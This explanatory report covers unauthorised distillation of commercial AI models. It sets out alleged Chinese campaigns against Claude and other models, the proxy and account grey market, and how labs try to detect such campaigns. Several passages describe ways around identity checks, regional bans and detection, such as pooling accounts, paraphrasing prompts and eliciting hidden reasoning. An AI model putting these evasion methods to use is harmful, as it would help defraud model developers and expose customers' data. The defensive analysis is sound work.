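# Unwanted distillation of AI models: how labs detect it, whom detection wrongly flags, and what it means for the spread of advanced AI

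## What is distillation, and when is it unwanted?

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is usually smaller or weaker, and after training it can do some of what the teacher does at a lower cost. AI companies routinely use the technique on their own models. It became a political issue in 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission, and the US government joined them. Chinese officials answered that distillation is a standard technique. Both claims can be true, because a developer can use a standard technique on another company's model without permission.

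### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though they credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They wanted such a method because the most accurate systems were very large networks, or groups of networks whose predictions engineers averaged, and both cost too much to run for millions of users.

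Their solution starts from the fact that a classifier produces a probability for every possible label, including the wrong ones. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability it assigns "carrot". Those ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises, and the bare label "BMW" has none of it. So Hinton and his co-authors trained the student to reproduce the whole list. For each example, training drives down the loss

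$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the teacher's probability for label $k$ and $p_k$ is the student's. Many of the interesting probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect this sum. The authors therefore divided both models' raw scores by a number they called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which flattens the distribution and makes the small values count.

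"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network, the student, was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. The student had learned about threes only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

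### Training on the teacher's text

A language model also produces probabilities, one step at a time: at each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A student can match those distributions position by position. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, did this with translation models and then tried something simpler. They had the teacher translate every sentence in the training set, and trained the student on the translations as if people had written them. The loss is

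$$L = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the source sentence (for a chatbot, the prompt), $\hat{y}$ is the text the teacher wrote, and $p$ is the probability that the student gives to that whole text. The less likely the student was to write what the teacher wrote, the higher the loss.

This is an approximation, because in principle the student should learn from every sentence the teacher might have written, each weighted by its probability, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush kept one high-scoring output per source sentence. In one of their language pairs, that output held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Students trained on text still did better than those trained on word probabilities on English to German, and about as well on Thai to English. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss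 of quality. They also noted that one could draw random samples from the teacher instead, because the full loss equals the average of $-\log p$ over such samples.

That remark matters for anyone copying a commercial model, because a chatbot's ordinary reply is a random sample of this kind. Customers reach these models through an API, a connection over which their software sends a prompt and receives the model's text, and they pay by volume. Providers don't share the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have produced, though some interfaces disclose a handful of top candidates. Word-by-word matching also works best when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies usually don't. Training on text needs neither the probabilities nor a shared vocabulary.

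Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that distillation today often just means prompting one model for material to train another. She added that it cannot be used to steal a model wholesale. The teacher's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, never leave the company, and the copier still needs the rest of a training pipeline.

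### What copiers collect

Copiers collect a model's answers, such as finished code, solved problems, and completed steps in a longer job. They also collect reasoning traces, and grades or tasks for reinforcement learning.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. A student model learns only from the tokens in its target text, so a trace teaches it more than the answer alone. If the target is a single number, the student can learn to make that number more likely without learning any method for finding it. A trace may run to thousands of tokens, and the student learns to predict every intermediate step, including the checks and abandoned attempts. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used traces from its R1 model to train smaller models. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these students outperformed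 small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes an Anthropic experiment on how much reasoning traces help a student model. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and a student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The experiment does not show how much worse a student trained only on answers would do. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and has an interest in showing that hidden reasoning is worth protecting.

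Labs hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic's API, for example, returns Claude's reasoning only in encrypted form, as the company explains in *Preserved thinking*. But copiers can ask the model for a substitute. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek sent prompts asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.

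Grades and tasks are used in a different kind of training, called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes main reasoning runs in which the model wrote 16 attempts at each question and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a person or a model has to judge open-ended writing. DeepSeek used its own earlier model, V3, to compare pairs of answers, and trained a scoring model on 66,000 of those pairs.

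A stronger model from another company can do the judging instead. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against written criteria, and that copiers also generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for their own models to practise on. A student trained this way learns the teacher's standards or practises on the teacher's tasks, and may never imitate a sentence the teacher wrote. Calling this distillation stretches the 2015 meaning, but fits the broader sense that Toner and the labs now use.

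### From prompt to training record

Suppose a developer wants a student that is better at arithmetic word problems. A script sends the teacher a question, with a request to show its working: "A shop sells pens at three for £2. What do twelve pens cost?" The teacher replies that twelve pens make four groups of three, which at £2 each come to £8. The script compares £8 with the known answer and discards the reply if they differ.

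It then saves a record with two fields. The input field holds the question, and the target field holds the reasoning and the answer. Each of these two parts is enclosed in markers so that the student learns where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. DeepSeek used a template like this for R1.

During training, the student processes the question and computes a probability for each token of the target. If it gives "four" a probability of 0.05 after "twelve pens make", that token adds $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, to the loss. Training adjusts the student's parameters, and if the probability rises to 0.6, the token's contribution falls to about 0.5. The same happens for every other token, over thousands of records. To collect a grade, the script would send the teacher the question and the student's own attempt, ask for a grade out of ten, and save it as a reward.

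Real projects differ mainly in scale and in how carefully they select answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

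### Distillation with permission

The most common legitimate use of distillation is a company shrinking its own model. Toner gives the example of Gemini Flash, which Google distils from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. In the original work on distillation, Hinton and colleagues at Google distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one, which kept more than 80% of the gain in accuracy on individual sounds that came from combining the ten. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of two other companies' models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, whose parameters anyone can download. It trained the Qwen versions on about 800,000 samples that it had prepared with R1.

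A developer can also allow its customers to distil its models. Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, customers may use outputs to fine-tune models inside OpenAI's services, so a business can train a small OpenAI model on the answers of a large one. They may also build models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they keep those models in house. Academics distil commercial models in their research, and Toner reports that the field largely accepts this as long as they are not trying to build a commercial competitor.

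### What makes a case unwanted

The basic test is whether the developer of the teacher model forbids distillation, and the three big American labs all do so in similar terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers own their outputs but may not use the service to train competing AI models, or resell access to it, unless Anthropic expressly approves. OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, with some exceptions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar developers from building competing models with the service and from extracting or replicating the models behind it.

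The word "competing" is open to interpretation. Anthropic's customer help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits tools for sentiment analysis, summarising and search, but not general-purpose chatbots. It also prohibits using outputs "as training targets for models". Taken literally, that would rule out the sentiment classifier that the same page allows. Anthropic presumably means training targets for competing models, but a cautious customer would want written confirmation.

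Labs also restrict access by location. Anthropic, citing national security, does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI and Google limit their services to listed countries or regions. A developer outside those areas breaks the rules by using the models at all, even before training its own. It can usually get access only by giving a false identity or buying from a reseller, and either one breaks further terms. OpenAI's agreement, for example, requires accurate account details and forbids customers to buy or sell API keys.

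In public, the labs stress concealment. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses the word "attacks" only for campaigns that are covert, industrial in scale and unauthorised. Anthropic's contract also prohibits distillation that falls outside this definition. For example, a European start-up that trained a chatbot on Claude's answers, under its own name and with its own credit card, would not be mounting an attack in this sense, but it would breach the contract and its distillation would still be unwanted. A programmer in China who uses Claude through a reseller to fix a bug breaks the regional rule but is not distilling the model.

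None of these tests depends on the training itself, which is the same in every case. DeepSeek prompted R1, kept the useful replies and trained smaller models on them. Anthropic accuses it of following the same steps with Claude. The record about the pens would be identical no matter who paid for the reply or what name they used. Anthropic published an example of the prompts that copiers send, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give complete and transparent reasoning, and conceded that it may seem benign on its own. While condemning the Chinese campaigns, US security agencies also recognised distillation as "a legitimate and useful technique" in an advisory quoted by Kobie (2026) in *What is AI distillation?*.

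Whether distillation is unwanted therefore depends on permission and conduct, and some cases are hard to classify. The Shanghai researchers published their method openly, as academics do, and according to Toner the field tends to accept such work. But the model they improved belongs to Alibaba, which competes with OpenAI. Whether their work counts as research or as helping a competitor depends on how one reads OpenAI's contract and on what happened to the model afterwards.

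### Timeline

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI said the same month that it had signs of distillation from its models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published findings about Chinese campaigns in early 2026. In April, Toner's Senate hearing took place and the White House issued a memorandum, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a distillation classifier in June, and American and Chinese officials met in Chengdu in July. The cut-off for new accounts under Anthropic's preserved-thinking rule was 31 August. Three US security agencies issued a joint advisory on 8 September, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic reported on its new defences on 12 October, and the Reuters review appeared on 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

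## How do copying campaigns reach the models?

A developer in China that wants Claude's answers in bulk first has to get past Anthropic's checks on its customers. Opening an account takes a phone number, a foreign credit card and a billing address that matches the card. Since September 2025, Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries has covered any business in which they hold a majority stake, directly or indirectly. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes these barriers in a May 2026 profile of the grey market for the newsletter ChinaTalk. She found that each barrier had given rise to businesses that sell ways around it, and that their customers extend far beyond AI labs.

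### Accounts and proxy services

The supply chain starts with people who sell accounts. Some register them in bulk, while others supply foreign phone numbers to receive confirmation codes, or payment cards that work outside China. Sellers can use forged documents and deepfaked video to pass identity checks. Agents also travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to complete the checks in person. Qian points to a precedent in the black market around the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, where sellers charged less than $30 for iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya.

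Proxy services, also called transfer stations, use these accounts to resell access. Each service runs a server outside China, and customers connect their software to that server instead of Anthropic's. The server forwards each request under one of the service's accounts and sends back the answer. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and don't need a foreign card or a VPN. The operator spreads requests across its accounts and replaces the ones Anthropic bans. Most businesses in the chain handle only one or two of these jobs. If Anthropic shuts down a proxy, the account sellers and customers remain, and according to Qian, a new proxy can replace it within hours.

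The customers include students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and companies, and smaller resellers who buy access wholesale. They want Claude for the same reasons as anyone else, but the official product isn't available to them. Qian thinks the Chinese government has little interest in stopping this trade, even though its rules require AI services to register and most transfer stations don't. She argues that Anthropic and the White House misread this market when they describe proxies as something a few labs designed for distillation.

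Anthropic's evidence partly supports her. In February the company described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. The studio bought access through Chinese resellers and generated about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, nearly the daily volume of one of the distillation campaigns in the same report. A fake account, or even heavy traffic through a proxy, is therefore weak evidence that someone is training a model.

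### Cheap access and customers' logs

Transfer stations usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of Claude, and Qian puts their prices 70 to 90% below the official ones. They can charge so little partly because they get access cheaply. Operators collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives to new API accounts, buy other people's unused quota and exploit discounts for companies and universities. They also divide subscriptions among several customers, which is profitable because Anthropic's Max plan costs a flat $200 and the same use costs far more through the API. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost operators almost nothing, though nobody knows how much of the market they supply.

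Some operators sell a cheap model under an expensive one's name. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany audited 17 proxies. Qian reports that access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, against 84% for the official version. This can hurt copiers as well as ordinary customers, because a lab that trains on a reseller's output may be copying the wrong model.

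Operators can also make money from their customers' conversations. Every request and response passes through the operator's server, which can keep a copy. If the customer is a programmer using a coding agent, the log may hold the original code, the model's attempts to fix a fault and the version that worked. Such a log records a real job and is nearly a finished training record of the kind described in the previous section. Some Chinese developers say that operators resell access mainly to attract customers and make their profit from the logs.

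It is less clear how often operators sell logs. Qian wrote in May that nobody had verified systematic harvesting and sale. She did find several datasets of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, but it was unclear who had collected them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), published on the website Lawfare, summarises her work without mentioning that the sales are unverified, and lists selling logs to Chinese model makers among the ways that proxies keep prices low. Uren's broader point doesn't depend on these sales, because he treats the logs as a by-product of a market that would exist anyway, financed by paying users who only want access.

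### Cloud platforms, aggregators and shared subscriptions

Besides transfer stations, Chinese labs use cloud providers, aggregators and the model developers' own APIs, according to the September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*.

Cloud providers offer other companies' models alongside their own computing services. Aggregators such as OpenRouter give programmers one connection to models from many developers. This is a legitimate business, and Qian contrasts its standard prices and open agreements with the transfer stations' methods. But it puts another company between the developer and the user, and the agencies say some aggregators automatically obscure the data that would identify who sent a request.

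The agencies also describe labs buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, which saves money just as it does when a reseller divides a Max plan. When a provider blocks one route, the labs' software automatically switches to another. The labs test the quality of the responses in case the provider has tampered with them, which might also catch a reseller's cheap substitute. Because the traffic is spread over several companies, each sees only part of a campaign.

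### The disclosed campaigns

The first published figures came in February 2026. Google described an attack that involved about 100,000 queries to Gemini (Uren, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had persistently tried to distil OpenAI's models, and that most hostile activity of this kind came from China (Caixin Global, *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). Anthropic gave the most detail, attributing more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

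MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of that total, and Anthropic caught its campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller. It collected reasoning and grades and, for politically sensitive questions, answers that Chinese censors would accept. DeepSeek probably wanted those answers to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

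In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic told two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Anthropic's September report added figures for five developers. The table shows all of Anthropic's counts, with daily averages calculated from its totals and dates.

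| Accused developer | Disclosed in | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not stated | over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | February | not stated | over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | not stated | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
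| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*), and Alibaba is responsible for roughly 80% of them. The totals are a poor guide to intensity because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek reached it in two weeks, at more than three times Moonshot's daily rate. In July, DeepSeek sent more exchanges per day than Anthropic had attributed to it in total in the February disclosure.

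The two Alibaba figures should not be added, because both cover the weeks from 1 May to 5 June. Anthropic has not said how much of the first count the second includes. If the traffic reported in the June letter was steady, about 23 million of its exchanges fell in the shared weeks. That would leave about 128 million for the following eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. This fits Anthropic's statement that the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba may have stepped up its collection after the letter, or Anthropic may have later found traffic from the earlier weeks that it had missed. The February figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover an earlier period than the September ones, so those figures can be added.

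The counts measure traffic, and copiers don't train on everything they collect. Anthropic says Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, sent over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, mostly to have Claude clean up material Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude grade outputs, and later targeted American models' cyber skills. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software and to research new model designs.

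Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but only Anthropic can see the traffic, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Shared infrastructure also makes attribution harder. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second, and some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore can't tell which lab wrote a request just from the proxy network that sent it.

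The US agencies' advisory accuses six companies, some of which also appear in Anthropic's reports. It adds StepFun and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime. It estimates that they have taken billions of tokens over "millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. Some of its details are doubtful. For example, it says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

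The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. The six companies in the advisory also gave no immediate response, according to *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*, a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle. The Chinese government has responded in general terms, without addressing the accounts or the volumes. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander". After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July, the Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a translation by Georgetown's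 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### Customers whose requests went to Claude

In September, Anthropic also made a new kind of accusation. It said that Moonshot had forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, Moonshot's model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, compared with roughly 850 at the peak of Alibaba's campaign. Many programmers send more than six in an hour.

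*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, distinguishes forwarding requests from distillation. A company that forwards requests needs the American model each time, while a student model can answer on its own after training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot did both, by saving at least some of the forwarded exchanges and using them for training. Forwarding seems to have been a fairly small part of Moonshot's activity. At the rate in those ten days, it would have produced under 3 million of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted over three months. But it would have given Moonshot strong answers to real customers' problems, which are hard to invent with a script.

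According to Anthropic, DeepSeek similarly looked for users who reached its models through coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and sent some of those users' requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic says that both DeepSeek and Moonshot also recovered reasoning that Claude's API hides.

Xiaomi, the electronics company, allegedly answered its customers with its own MiMo models first, saved the sessions, and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data, using more than 400,000 requests and over 1,500 accounts. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model for free, and then extended the offer, to attract developers whose sessions it could use. The main evidence is that most of the Claude traffic began just as the free period was ending. The timing would be the same if Xiaomi had offered the trial for ordinary marketing reasons and only decided afterwards to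 use the data.

Whatever the motive, forwarding exposed customers' data to a company they had not chosen. Anthropic gives several examples:

- A user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army gave Kimi surveillance records of one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally.
- An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese firms.
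- An employee of a Chinese technology company used DeepSeek to analyse documents that set out the full specifications and goals of its flagship AI programme.
- An IT operator gave DeepSeek working credentials for a Russian government database, while handling data from an agency associated with the Ministry of Defence.
- Engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek to make a tool that checks a person's movements against police records.

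Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these people had reached MiMo through aggregators that are popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic says it has no indication that the sessions included Americans' data.

Anthropic describes the forwarding as silent and believes the customers were unaware of it. In the same report, however, it acknowledges that it does not know whether Moonshot notified its customers. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, according to 林.

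In September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating the two companies, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Stan writes that the regulator had summoned all seven labs that Anthropic named and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, but had not decided on any penalty. Neither company had commented publicly by 22 September. The investigation suggests that the regulator found the allegations serious enough to check. But it concerns Chinese users' data leaving the country, and it does not focus on Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of by far the largest campaign. An official finding against Moonshot or DeepSeek could confirm that they forwarded requests without showing whether they trained on the answers.

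### Bought transcripts

A lab can also buy other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' apps or through routing services, and it says these businesses recorded the conversations and sold them. Qian could not verify this trade in logs in May. Anthropic names a buyer, but it does not name the vendors or say how many transcripts SenseTime bought.

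Model developers have a harder time stopping labs from buying transcripts. The requests come from people with ordinary reasons to use Claude, who may never learn that anyone kept a copy. The buyer doesn't need an account, and the developer may see nothing that looks like a campaign. Anthropic's totals of exchanges therefore leave out an unknown number of transcripts that labs bought. Banning the reseller's accounts would cut off new transcripts, but the buyer would keep the ones it already had.

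Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax created the service to collect training data. The product list alone is weak evidence, because a reseller with no interest in training would also focus on models that people in China cannot buy directly. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, because it would give MiniMax, which Anthropic had already accused of distillation, access to other people's conversations with the models it wanted to copy.

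## How do labs spot distillation in their traffic?

A request that a copier sends to collect training data can be identical to one from an ordinary customer. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug and explain the fix may want working software or an example to train a model on. Developers therefore look for patterns across many requests and accounts. Toner (2026) told the Senate that distillation is one of several kinds of misuse that providers already try to detect. The methods for detecting them overlap, because a network of fake accounts leaves similar traces whether its customers are copiers or scammers. Most of what outsiders know about these methods comes from Anthropic and from the September advisory by three US security agencies.

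### How an account behaves

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to watch for unusual behaviour by individual accounts. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, lists four warning signs from their advisory:

- Users reach one account from several internet addresses and with different software.
- The account runs day and night, without the breaks a person would take.
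- Its usage is out of proportion to its subscription.
- It is new and goes straight to its usage limit, whereas most customers build up gradually.

Each sign has a plausible link to distillation. Teams that share a premium subscription log in from different places, and their scripts run at all hours. Someone who expects to lose an account within days has a reason to use it up quickly. Anthropic says new accounts show the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse.

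Paganini cautions that any one of these signs might mean nothing, and says the agencies are relying on the combination. But several signs can have the same innocent cause. Suppose a start-up's new customer-service bot answers questions all night, sends requests from a cloud provider's changing addresses, and reaches the account's limit in its first week. It shows three of the four signs, all because software is sending the requests. A lab that counted each sign as separate evidence would badly overestimate the chance that the start-up is distilling.

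Copiers can also avoid showing these signs by using so many accounts that each sends only a few requests. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say that the Chinese developer StepFun used pools of employee accounts and balanced the load between them. The accounts through which Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' requests averaged fewer than six requests a day, so a volume limit low enough to catch them would also catch nearly everyone else.

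When evidence is weak, labs can check a user's identity before deciding whether to ban the account. When Anthropic sees signs that an account is reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, it can ask the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. In February Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes fraudsters exploited most. These checks stop casual abuse, but account sellers already recruit real people to pass them.

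### What accounts have in common

Accounts that look harmless on their own may share a payment card, an internet address or a daily pattern of activity. In DeepSeek's first campaign, Anthropic found accounts with identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It concluded that DeepSeek was spreading its requests across accounts to collect answers faster and avoid detection. SecureWorld reports that the agencies also mention similar registration details and frequent switching between models.

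Anthropic's September report describes a case, not involving distillation, in which Anthropic traced an account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Someone had created the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and ran it through American servers that hid its origin. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for virus research.

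Clustering extends this reasoning to thousands of accounts. A program links any two accounts that share something unusual, then treats each connected group as a possible campaign. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a proxy address with C, all three end up in one group even if A and C share nothing. The method fails if the shared feature is too common. A large university may send all its traffic through a few addresses, and a program that treated those addresses as unusual would group all the students there into one campaign. Anthropic says it has tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts, but it has not explained how they work.

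A simple public version appears in Security Arsenal's *AA26-251a* (2026), a guide that a security company published on the day of the advisory. Its rule groups one day's requests by internet address and applies three tests:

1. The address sent more than 500 requests or served more than five accounts.
2. At least six hours passed between its first and last request.
3. Its accounts averaged more than 100 requests each.

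If 40 researchers at a university share an address and send 120 requests each, the rule flags them all. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account made about 850 exchanges a day. If every account had its own address, the rule would flag thousands of addresses without connecting them. It would also flag any small business with a busy server. It would miss Moonshot's forwarding accounts, at six requests a day and one account per address. The six-hour test is also weaker than Security Arsenal intended. According to a note in the code, people don't work for six hours without a break, but the rule measures only the time between the first and last request, so anyone who uses Claude at breakfast and again after dinner meets the test.

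Copiers try to remove the links between their accounts. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. Each virtual card has its own number, so two accounts need not share one. Buying these in bulk can leave other traces, such as hundreds of registrations from neighbouring addresses, and Security Arsenal recommends looking for them. It also recommends limiting usage for each payment method or device, because a copier can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts.

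Traffic that arrives through other companies is harder to link to a single operation. Moonshot's first campaign used hundreds of accounts of different types over several access routes, which Anthropic says made it harder to recognise as one operation. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that operators also strip out identifying information. The model's developer may then have little to compare except the prompts.

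### What the prompts have in common

The data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". A consultancy could use the same text in its own software, so a single copy would not be evidence of distillation. But Anthropic says that variations on such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

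Repetition alone would not be suspicious. The consultancy's software might send its prompt 30,000 times a month, but those requests would all come from one paying customer. If 300 accounts that claim to be separate customers each send the same prompt 100 times, they may be connected. They might also have installed the same app or copied a template from the internet. A lab can search for the template and check whether the accounts also share payment cards, addresses or working hours.

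To find variations, a program needs a measure of similarity. Anthropic has not published its own, but a common method is to cut each text into overlapping runs of three words and count how many runs two texts share. The opening of the data-analyst prompt has 13 words, and so 11 runs. If a copier changes "data" to "market", three runs change and eight stay the same. The two versions contain 14 different runs between them, so their similarity is

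$$\frac{8}{14} \approx 0.57$$

Two prompts that different people wrote independently would usually score close to zero. A copier can defeat this measure by having a model rewrite the whole prompt each time. The lab can then compare prompts by meaning, using a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. This catches paraphrases, but it also makes honest requests for data analysis score as more similar to each other.

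Anthropic names two more hallmarks of a distillation campaign: a very large volume of queries in a few areas, and a focus on subjects that are especially valuable for training, such as coding and using software tools. SecureWorld reports that the agencies saw thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use". That is convincing for millions of queries, but a few thousand on one topic is normal for a company with one product. Many legitimate customers also generate training data. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written. A business building an in-house spam filter might ask for 50,000 invented emails, and its traffic would be as repetitive and narrow as that of someone copying the model.

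Requests for the model's reasoning are stronger evidence, because few customers need it. Alibaba allegedly added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. A lab that knows such an instruction can search all its traffic for it. Other requests look like steps in preparing training data. Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning traces, and Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that went through this process in ten days. Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model.

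Finding a campaign doesn't necessarily end it. Anthropic knew enough about Alibaba's campaign to write to two senators on 10 June, but its count of Alibaba's exchanges continues through July. Alibaba's fixed instruction should have been among the easiest patterns to search for. Either Anthropic had not yet found all the accounts that used it, or Alibaba was replacing accounts faster than Anthropic could ban them.

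### Classifiers

A classifier can catch variations that nobody has listed, whereas searching for a known instruction catches only that instruction. To build one, a lab trains a model to distinguish requests in distillation campaigns it has already identified from ordinary requests. The classifier scores each new request, and the lab acts on those that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more copiers but also flags more innocent users.

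Anthropic said in February that it had several classifiers for distillation, including one kind that looks for attempts to draw out reasoning. It strengthened them when it launched Fable 5 in June. By October it was using a two-stage classifier on most of its current commercial models, according to 许. Two-stage classifiers usually run a quick check on every request and a slower, more accurate one on whatever the first one flags, because running the slower check on all of a large company's traffic would be impractical.

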